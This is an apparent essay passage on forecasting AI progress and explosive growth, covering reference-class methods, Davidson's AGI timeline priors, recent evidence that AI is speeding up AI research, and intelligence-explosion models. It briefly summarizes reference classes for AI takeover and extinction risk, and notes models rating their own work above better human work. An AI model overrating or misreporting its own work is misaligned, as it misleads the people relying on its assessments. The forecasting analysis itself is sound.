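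The discussion also showed how hard it is to pick an "obvious" class. Hanson thought the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was the record of earlier contacts between human societies. Someone replied by asking why the obvious view wasn't a trend in which contacts became more peaceful as technology advanced, which would imply that very advanced aliens would be very peaceful. Hanson's view takes the average of past encounters, while the alternative extends a trend in those same encounters.

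Yudkowsky's condition is too strict as a general rule. Large dams are far from identical, but their record still improves cost forecasts. Hanson's continuum is a better description, but it also weakens his position, because the experimental support for outside views comes from the end with many similar cases, far from his growth modes.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term "outside view". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* lists things he had heard people call outside views, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and feeling that a claim sounds too weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved an actual reference class. One well-known forecast of AI timelines appeared on both this list and his list of inside views.

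Kokotajlo complains that weaker methods benefit from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. He suggests naming the specific method instead, and describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since it can have fewer cases and looser similarities. In these terms, Roodman extends a trend, Hanson mostly argues by analogy, and Yudkowsky reasons about causes with some use of analogy. Naming the methods this way doesn't show who is right, but it makes it harder to defend a forecast about the world economy with evidence about student essays.

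Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes about whether AI will transform society are largely disputes about history. People disagree about how far back to look and whether progress speeds up, stays steady or fades, and technical knowledge of AI doesn't settle either question. Fisher and Severini think neither question has a scientific answer. They also think that people who expect a transformation carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must show that history has followed much the same process throughout.

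That burden falls on Kurzweil, who extends one law of progress across the whole history of the universe, but not on Yudkowsky, who expects change because the process will be different. Fisher and Severini also give two examples that suggest history can at least rule out some methods. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, but use in the United States has since reached about 92 percent. Adams expected too much acceleration and Modis expected too early a limit, so a curve isn't reliable merely because it is cautious or daring.

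### Five tests

The successful cases suggest some practical tests for a reference class:

- Much the same causes should produce the past cases and the new one, since a trend may break when its causes change.
- There should be enough independent cases. Two hundred assignments by one student reveal a lot about that student and very little about anyone else.
- The past data should measure the thing the forecaster wants to predict.
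- The forecaster should choose the class before knowing what answer it gives. A list that someone compiled for another purpose is safer than a new one.
- The method should have worked when tried on earlier dates, using only what came before them.

The table applies these tests to the four main ways of using the past.

| Test | Recent steady trend | Human history as one curve | Growth modes | History of life |
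|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same causes | Yes, as long as people do the research | Doubtful, since the link between output and population broke | Only in a general way | Possibly, if AI is a new kind of designer |
| Independent cases | Many years and countries, but one era | One history | Three speed-ups | Two breaks |
| Same quantity | Yes | Mostly, but early output is a guess based on population | No, it changes from brains to people to output | No agreed unit |
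| Class chosen first | Mostly | Partly, since the starting date is a choice | Partly, since brains look important only in hindsight | No |
| Worked on earlier dates | Usually, but not at the great transitions | Until about the 1970s | Better on speed than on dates | Gives no figures to check |

The recent trend does best overall. Its two centuries of output figures from many countries look like thousands of independent cases, but there are fewer than that because the countries share technology and trade. The figures also all come from the industrial era, which makes them an excellent reference class for forecasting growth within that era but not for forecasting its end.

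The single curve comes from one history. More data points from that history would make the curve smoother but wouldn't show what would have happened in a different one. Kremer's five separated regions are better evidence for his theory than the long series because they came closer to being independent cases.

The history of life scores worst, but that shouldn't count heavily against Yudkowsky's own argument. He said in 2010 that he would rather reason from causes to "weak, vague predictions" than compare AI with earlier events. The low score does count against using the same comparison to predict a date or a growth rate.

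### Forecasts from 10,000 BCE and 1700

The last test is the easiest to apply with numbers. A hypothetical forecaster in 10,000 BCE has Hanson's figures up to that date and wants to predict the world economy in 1700. Population stands in for output, as it does in Hanson's series.

Hunter populations doubled every 230,000 years. At that pace, the population would have grown by only about 4 percent in 11,700 years (2^(11,700/230,000) ≈ 1.036), but it actually grew about 145-fold.

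An accelerating curve would have done no better. Hanson's early figures show no speed-up during the hunting era, so a forecaster would have had little reason to fit one. Even with Roodman's later estimate of B, 0.55, the curve would still have predicted growth of about 4 percent by 1700 and reached infinity some 600,000 years later.

Before farming began, someone forecasting from past growth modes could have predicted its growth rate roughly, but not when it would start. The jump from animal brains to hunting made growth 148 times as fast. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to about 1,550 years, which is surprisingly close to Hanson's figure of 860 for farming. But brains had doubled 16 times before hunting took over, and if hunting had lasted for as many doublings, farming would have begun about 1.7 million years later than it did.

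A forecaster in 1700 who wanted to predict world output in 2000 could have started from world population, which had grown by about 40 percent in the previous two centuries. If that pace continued for three more centuries, population would rise by about two thirds, and output with it. An accelerating curve that starts from the same pace, again with B at 0.55, gives an increase of about 80 percent by 2000 and reaches infinity around 2780. Actual world output rose about fifty-fold between 1820 and 2000 alone.

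A forecaster in 1700 who extrapolated from past growth modes would have had two speed-ups to go on, of 148 and 267 times. Dividing farming's 860-year doubling time by these gives a new doubling time of three to six years. The new era would start around the year 3000 if farming lasted for as many doublings as the hunting era, or around 9000 if it lasted for as many as the era of brain growth. On Hanson's figures, faster growth actually began around 1730.

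| Method | From 10,000 BCE, looking to 1700 | From 1700, looking to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent steady trend | 4% growth | 65% growth |
| Accelerating curve | 4% growth | 80% growth |
| Growth modes | Doubling every 1,550 years, starting in 1.7 million years | Doubling every 3 to 6 years, starting around 3000 or 9000 |
| History of life | No figure | No figure |
| What happened | 145-fold growth, doubling every 860 years | More than 50-fold growth, doubling every 58 and later 15 years |

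Neither farming nor industry needed a new kind of designer, so Yudkowsky's argument from the history of life gave no particular reason to expect either. Someone relying on it in 1700 could have correctly said that human minds were capable of much faster progress than before, but could not have predicted that this progress was about to begin.

The growth modes do best at forecasting the speed of the new era. The first forecast was about half the right speed, and the second was three to five times too fast, measured against the 15-year doubling time. Some of this success may be luck, because there were only two trials and Hanson estimated the doubling times in hindsight. The forecast dates were wrong by more than a thousand years in 1700 and by more than a million in 10,000 BCE, so his method's dates for the next jump deserve very little trust.

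These trials are also unfair to the steady trend. Each starting date falls shortly before a transition we already know about, so choosing it breaks the rule against looking at the answer first. In most centuries between 10,000 BCE and 1700, a forecaster who expected the next hundred years to resemble the last few hundred would have been roughly right. An American in 1900 who extended the growth in output per person since 1820 would have forecast the whole twentieth century well. The steady trend is usually the best guide to the next few decades, but a forecaster in 1700 could not have learned from it that growth would soon speed up.

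## Combining several reference classes into one forecast

No single use of the past passed all five tests, but forecasters don't have to pick just one. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser suggested that they use several reference classes, weight each by how relevant it seems, and then adjust the result for what else they know about the case. People often choose restaurants this way, reading reviews, asking a friend and remembering which food they usually like, but trusting some of these more than others.

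### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Two forecasters want to estimate the chance that annual growth in world output will exceed 30 percent by 2100. They agree on what each of three reference classes implies but weight them differently.

| Reference class | Chance of growth above 30% | First forecaster's weight | Adds | Second forecaster's weight | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
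| Recent steady growth | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 points | 0.8 | 0.8 points |
| Past growth modes | 30% | 0.3 | 9 points | 0.15 | 4.5 points |
| One accelerating curve | 90% | 0.2 | 18 points | 0.05 | 4.5 points |
| Combined forecast | | | 27.5% | | 9.8% |

Each class adds its probability multiplied by its weight to the combined forecast. Most of the first forecast comes from the accelerating curve, although it has the lowest weight. Moving another 0.1 of weight to it from steady growth would add 8.9 percentage points, while cutting the steady-growth probability from 1 percent to zero would remove only half a point. The two forecasters should therefore focus their debate on the curve.

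Forecasters should average the probabilities from different reference classes rather than the growth rates. If one class implies 2 percent growth in 2100 and another implies 40 percent, neither supports the average of 21 percent.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compared 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries with 10,000 years of accelerating world output. Based on those trends alone, he would give some weight to both. He would favor the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and the long record for later dates.

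In a summary published by his employer, Open Philanthropy, Davidson put the chance that AI will cause explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more, after also considering economic theory. He multiplied two estimates to get this figure: a chance of over 30 percent that human-level AI arrives early enough, and a chance of over a third that it then causes explosive growth.

Surveyed experts expect slower growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one in ten chance of at least 10 percent. The first forecaster's 27.5 percent looks high by comparison, although growth would have another fifty years after 2050 to speed up.

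### How steady growth should change the weights

Suppose growth then stays steady for some years. Each reference class implied a different probability of this beforehand. The forecaster multiplies each class's old weight by the probability that class implied, then divides the results by their total so that the new weights add up to 1.

| Reference class | Old weight | Chance it gave to steady growth | Product | New weight |
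|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent steady growth | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Past growth modes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One accelerating curve | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With the new weights, the first forecast falls from 27.5 to about 17 percent, and the second from 9.8 to about 7 percent. The accelerating curve loses more than half its weight, while the growth modes gain a little because they also imply steady growth until the next jump. For simplicity, the calculation leaves each class's forecast for 2100 unchanged, although fewer years remain for growth to speed up.

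A forecaster can count each piece of evidence only once. Someone who already gave the accelerating curve a low weight because growth stopped speeding up in the 1960s can't lower that weight again for the same reason.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one class is right. Muehlhauser cites Monteith and colleagues (2011), who found that standard Bayesian averaging often did worse than cruder methods because it makes this assumption. Methods that allowed for mixtures of models did better than either. The world economy might also be a mixture, for example if it grows in jumps that come sooner when there are more people. But we can't test growth forecasts the way Monteith and colleagues tested their methods, because we have data on only one world economy.

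### Adjusting the result

Muehlhauser's last step is to adjust the combined forecast using an inside view. He gives the example of computer chips, whose speed at doing one operation after another had risen for decades. An outside view would have extended that trend, but engineers knew that power use and heat were becoming a problem, and the trend broke in 2004.

One reader suspected hindsight. Muehlhauser replied that a researcher looking through old industry reports for another project had found that they described the main problems well in advance and were quite accurate about when these would become serious. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the trend would break, and the industry's targets for chip speed stayed far too high for several more years. Experts can evidently know enough to adjust a forecast and still not adjust it.

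### A forecast from years of failure

Davidson also combined reference classes to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet.

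He starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that, after n failures, the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year is one attempt, the rule gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, which is absurdly high. The forecast also depends on the length of an attempt, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) later proposed a different correction for events spread over time.

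Davidson's solution is to choose a lower chance of success in the first year, p. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is

1/(n + 1/p).

With p at 1/300, the yearly chance falls only to 1/364 after 64 failures. Someone who began by expecting AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades without it. After n failures, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + 1/p + m − 1). For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, that is 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

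Four reference classes guided Davidson's choice of p.

| Reference class | What it suggests for p | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field of science tried to build | Above 1/3,000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
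| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class includes 11 successful projects with a median length of 75 years, but choosing successes makes such projects look easier than they are. The third class is a reason not to set p too high, because if scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and p is high for all of them, several should arrive every decade, and they don't. Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak and chose 1/300 by judgement, without a formula.

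### Starting dates and effort

The search for AGI arguably began long before 1956. The table shows how the chance of AGI by 2036 depends on the starting date.

| Start of the search | p = 1/100 | p = 1/300 | p = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computers about as powerful as a brain became affordable | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650, when philosophers began trying to put reasoning into symbols | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
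| 5000 BCE, counting every year equally | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5000 BCE, counting years by technological progress | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

If every year counted equally, seven thousand years of failure would almost rule out success soon. When Davidson instead weights each year by how fast technology was advancing, the period from 5000 BCE to 1956 counts as only 139 modern years. The starting date then matters much less than p.

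Counting effort instead of years raises the estimate. Davidson treats each 1 percent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one attempt. He assumes this total grows by 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research as a whole, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 16 years to 2036 become about 40, and the 64 years of failure become about 159. With p still at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 to 8 percent.

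Davidson's third measure is the computing power used to train the largest AI system, which he expected to grow between about 2,000-fold and 2-million-fold by 2036. This measure gives a probability of 15 percent, partly because he puts half the weight on a late starting date.

He then combined the three measures, giving each an initial weight of 30 percent and leaving 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimates for the probability of AGI were 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found reasonable gave 1 to 18 percent for 2036 and 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

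### The estimates in 2026

AGI in Davidson's sense did not arrive by 2025. He had calculated that this would lower his probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent, mostly because fewer years would be left.

Forecasters who also consider what AI can do give much higher figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, under a slightly different definition. If AGI arrives, that expert gives a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050. Even these forecasts may be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had advanced faster over the previous 18 months than AI experts or superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) had expected.

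Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AGI much sooner, with a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Several simple extrapolations put an earlier milestone, AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers, between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the biggest influence on their forecast was a single report about the recent pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic, and models that share evidence can all be wrong for the same reason.

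Davidson meant his 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 as a starting point that left out how close AI already was. As a final forecast, it now looks much too low. Karnofsky used it as a starting point in 2021, when his own estimate for 2100 was about two thirds. To get there from 20 percent, he needed evidence eight times as likely if transformative AI is coming this century as if it isn't. Starting from one in a thousand, he would have needed evidence about 2,000 times as likely. A few years of rapid progress in AI could plausibly provide a factor of eight but hardly a factor of 2,000, so the starting point matters a great deal even when everyone expects to revise it.

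### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

The choice of class matters even more when nothing comparable has happened before. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. The estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | Average chance of extinction |
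|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Animals that died out after humans arrived | 6.7% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | None has caused human extinction | 3.9% |
| Faulty products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents | 0.07% |
| Known threats to humanity | Asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest, and neither class fits AI well. Humans killed many animals by hunting them and taking their land, but AI might do nothing similar. An asteroid has no goals and can't respond to attempts to stop it.

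The figure for threatening inventions depends heavily on the statistical rule, because no invention has ever caused human extinction. If ten past inventions had looked threatening, Freitas-Groff's rule would give the next one a 4.5 percent chance of causing extinction, while Laplace's would give 8.3 percent. The type of average matters too. A geometric mean, which gives small figures more influence, lowers the result for intelligent species from 6.7 to 0.5 percent.

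Freitas-Groff calls the survey rough, and it does contain mistakes. For example, it gives 30.5 percent as the average estimate of AI's future share of the economy, which is below the smallest figure in that group, 34.3 percent. The exact averages are therefore unreliable, but correcting these mistakes would not remove the huge differences between the classes.

### Who chooses the weights?

Combining classes may not end reference class tennis, because forecasters can argue about the weights instead. Davidson admits he set his weights by intuition. A forecaster who wants a high probability can give the accelerating curve more weight, and the arithmetic will make the result look more objective than it is.

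Equal weights don't solve this. In the invented example, they would give a forecast of about 40 percent. But if someone split recent steady growth into separate classes for electricity, computers and the internet, each still implying 1 percent, equal weights would give about 25 percent. Leaving a class out has an even larger effect because it gives that class a weight of zero, and readers may not notice the omission.

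Freitas-Groff replies that using several classes at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. For example, people who expect AI to cause extinction are probably relying on what humans did to other animals. Davidson published an online tool that lets readers replace his weights with their own.

One can also work backwards from a forecast to the weights it requires. In the invented example, a forecast that puts the chance of explosive growth below 5 percent requires a weight under 0.045 on the accelerating curve, even if all the remaining weight goes to steady growth. A forecast above 50 percent requires a weight of more than one third on the curve, even if the rest goes to growth modes. People who hold either view would then have to defend a specific degree of confidence in the curve, which is harder than insisting that their own reference class is the right one.

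This defence of averaging works only if forecasters publish their weights and the figure for each class. A reader who sees only "27.5 percent" cannot tell that almost two thirds of it comes from a single disputed curve.

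## Whether the causes of past trends are changing now

People did the research behind every growth figure in the record. If their number and speed limited past progress, machines that do research would remove that limit, and the old trends would become a poor guide under Yudkowsky's rule about changed causes. On Alexander's reading, such machines would also restore the feedback that broke down around 1960. But if the pace of progress depends mainly on something else, such as how long companies take to reorganise around an invention, steady growth could continue even if AI did most of the research.

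### Faster progress at OpenAI

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a piece of text) across a huge body of writing and code. To measure how well this has worked, researchers show the model new text and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69.

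In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In this fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, a model that gave the correct next token a 50 percent chance would give it 51 percent a year later. At the new rate, it would give it 58 percent. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

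This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own falling curve, the company's chief science officer points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write working code (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI made most of its progress before 2026 in that stage. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). So the slow years used as the baseline were not slow for AI as a whole.

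Two indexes that combine many tests of ability show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer.

The data have other weaknesses. They come from one company, and the sample of unseen code is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how the models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either. Pachocki acknowledges this and three other problems, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a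 pacing proposal*.

### Catching up, or AI improving AI?

Even a real break in the trend might have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and had spare computing power to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition. The user treats this as the explanation that others have to improve on, without claiming that it is definitely right.

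OpenAI's own figures give the idea some support. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached at greater expense. If catching up explains the rest too, the fall should slow once the backlog of ideas runs out.

The best evidence that AI itself is responsible comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined the company's internal data. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. But Anthropic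 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind that guess.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, disputes that AIs doing research caused Anthropic's rate of progress to double in late 2025. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AIs doing research for that. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

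This is a good objection, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits it fairly well. Progress on three of its four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure allows models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Progress on it didn't speed up, perhaps because recent training had not focused on that kind of work.

But nostalgebraist's account explains the timing without showing that AI contributed little. Anthropic says its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. The increase in code can therefore greatly overstate the increase in useful work. The whole company's progress may speed up by even less, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. AI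 is very probably speeding up AI research by now, but the public evidence doesn't establish by how much. A second doubling at either company without a new training method would be much harder to explain as late arrival.

### Work that is easy to check

METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. At first this length doubled about every seven months, which means it grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on an update in early 2026, puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

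*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November report, and its title summarises the overall result. The newer tests take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Progress is still exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but the models' judgement is weaker. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

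Mathematics shows what AI can do when answers are easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, the claim that if a formula built from powers of several variables passes a simple test at every point, another formula of the same kind can undo it. Mathematicians had tried to settle the conjecture for decades when, in 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that it is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that anyone can verify the counterexample extremely quickly, but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

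That is original research by any ordinary standard, so it is very hard to defend the claim that AI can only repeat what people have done. Some AI development work is also easy to check, such as making a program run faster. But developers also have to choose which experiments to run with limited computing power, and they may wait months to learn whether they chose well. That delay makes reinforcement learning harder to apply to these choices. The case for a new generating process depends on whether skill at easily checked tasks carries over to choosing experiments.

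### The economy so far

National statistics show very little change. American output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That is not far above the long-run growth of 1.7 percent a year in output per person, although the two measures differ.

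Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money went on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the figure to about 0.6 percent. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Most of the measured effect so far comes from spending on AI and from people feeling richer because of it, which any investment boom can produce.

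These figures are a poor test of whether AI is changing research. Suppose, for illustration, that AI researchers produce 0.1 percent of national output. If AI doubled their output, national output would rise by only 0.1 percent, too little to notice. The larger effects would come later, when other businesses used the results. The break in OpenAI's loss also came only in February 2026, so companies had little time to use the newer models before the third quarter ended, whereas factories took decades to profit from electricity.

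However, lags can be used to explain away any disappointing figure. Businesses may not have adapted to AI yet, in which case today's models would raise output later even if AI stopped improving. Or the models may be unable to do the jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives reasons to suspect that they can't: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, often compare models with older models rather than with people, and sometimes resemble what developers trained the models to do.

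Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The test largely removes the delay in adoption, because the models get the work straight away. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

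So lags alone don't explain the slow effect on the economy. But the results of the same test are no reason to expect slow progress. The best model in November, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent against Epoch's standard, while the leaders in October scored 65 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in under a month. The remaining 18 points may still include the judgement that makes an employee worth hiring.

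### Harder ideas and more researchers

A new kind of researcher might still find that each discovery makes the next one harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied how much research it took to keep various trends going. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put far more money and people into research. The same amount of research achieved an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971.

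In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses this finding to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than any human. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved over forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so handing them to machines will not remove it.

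Thorstad also thinks advocates underestimate how much growth they are assuming. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, it grows that much in under 18 months and reaches infinity soon afterwards. Thorstad says such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he cites the 1960 population forecast as a warning.

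The main reply to the argument that ideas are getting harder to find is that AI can increase the number of researchers. If AI can do research as well as a person, doubling the efficiency of its software lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* models this process, with efficiency A increasing at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β.

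Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. The table combines that figure, and two less favourable ones, with different assumptions about extra researchers.

| Research done by twice as many researchers | Research needed for the next doubling | Time the next doubling takes |
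|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.14 times as much | 0.57 times as long |
| 1.41 times as much | 1.14 times as much | 0.81 times as long |
| 1.41 times as much | 1.41 times as much | the same |
| 1.41 times as much | 2 times as much | 1.41 times as long |

If AI software is like chips, progress accelerates even when extra researchers are much less useful than the first ones. Bloom's eighteen-fold drop is therefore weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. But Roodman estimated that for American productivity as a whole, each doubling cut the return on research spending to about an eighth. Doubling the number of researchers could not come close to making up for that. Nobody knows which estimate applies better to AI research once it is automated.

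The model also assumes that labour is the only thing in short supply. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Automated researchers would therefore need to have clever ideas and also keep finding or producing better data.

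Computing power is another limit. Some methods help a little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, so part of the past gain from new methods depended on bigger computers. If the number of AI researchers grew but their computers stayed the same, they would lose that part of the gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably remeasure their progress every few months. Companies could publish the data needed to check this.

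Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is that if nine tenths of the steps in a process become instant and the rest don't change, the whole process can only become ten times as fast. Even then, a decade of progress would take a year. Thorstad also allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is strong against machines thousands of times as intelligent as people, but much weaker against transformative AI, which only has to do the work that people already do.

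### How long each round of improvement takes

Ord has a different objection to forecasts that reach infinity. In equations like Roodman's, every gain feeds back immediately, but real improvements come in rounds, because developers have to design, train and test one AI system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

Suppose an AI system starts with an ability of 1, and each round adds the square of its current ability. Its ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five rounds, more than three million. It remains finite after any number of rounds. If ability instead grew continuously, at a rate per round equal to its square, it would reach infinity in the time that the first round takes.

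To reach infinite ability by a particular date, the system must complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds must shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Halving the length each time, as in Yudkowsky's 36-month example, is fast enough, and ability would then become infinite even if each round added only 1 to it. Rounds of 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (a year divided by the number of the round) shorten too slowly, because their total length grows without limit. For Yudkowsky's example to work, engineers would eventually have to redesign and build chips in almost no time.

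Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation time can shrink towards zero. The forum user who explained OpenAI's break cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If each round took at least three months and doubled the system's ability, ability could rise at most 16-fold a year. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, don't need a new training run and could come faster, but they also take some time.

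Ord's argument therefore rules out infinite growth, but growth could still reach most of the speed that the curve predicts. He expects it could be faster than exponential for a while, until the rounds can't get any shorter. This gives forecasters a reason to look at how long the rounds take and ignore the exact year in which a curve becomes infinite.

### Where forecasters stand

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Pachocki similarly thinks a burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

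Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He and Patel are forecasting slightly different things, but their dates are roughly a decade apart, even though both have seen the same results in mathematics. Patel is right that those results are a reason to expect AI sooner. It is less certain that skill at proofs will carry over to AI development, given how models did on METR's and Epoch's tests of judgement.

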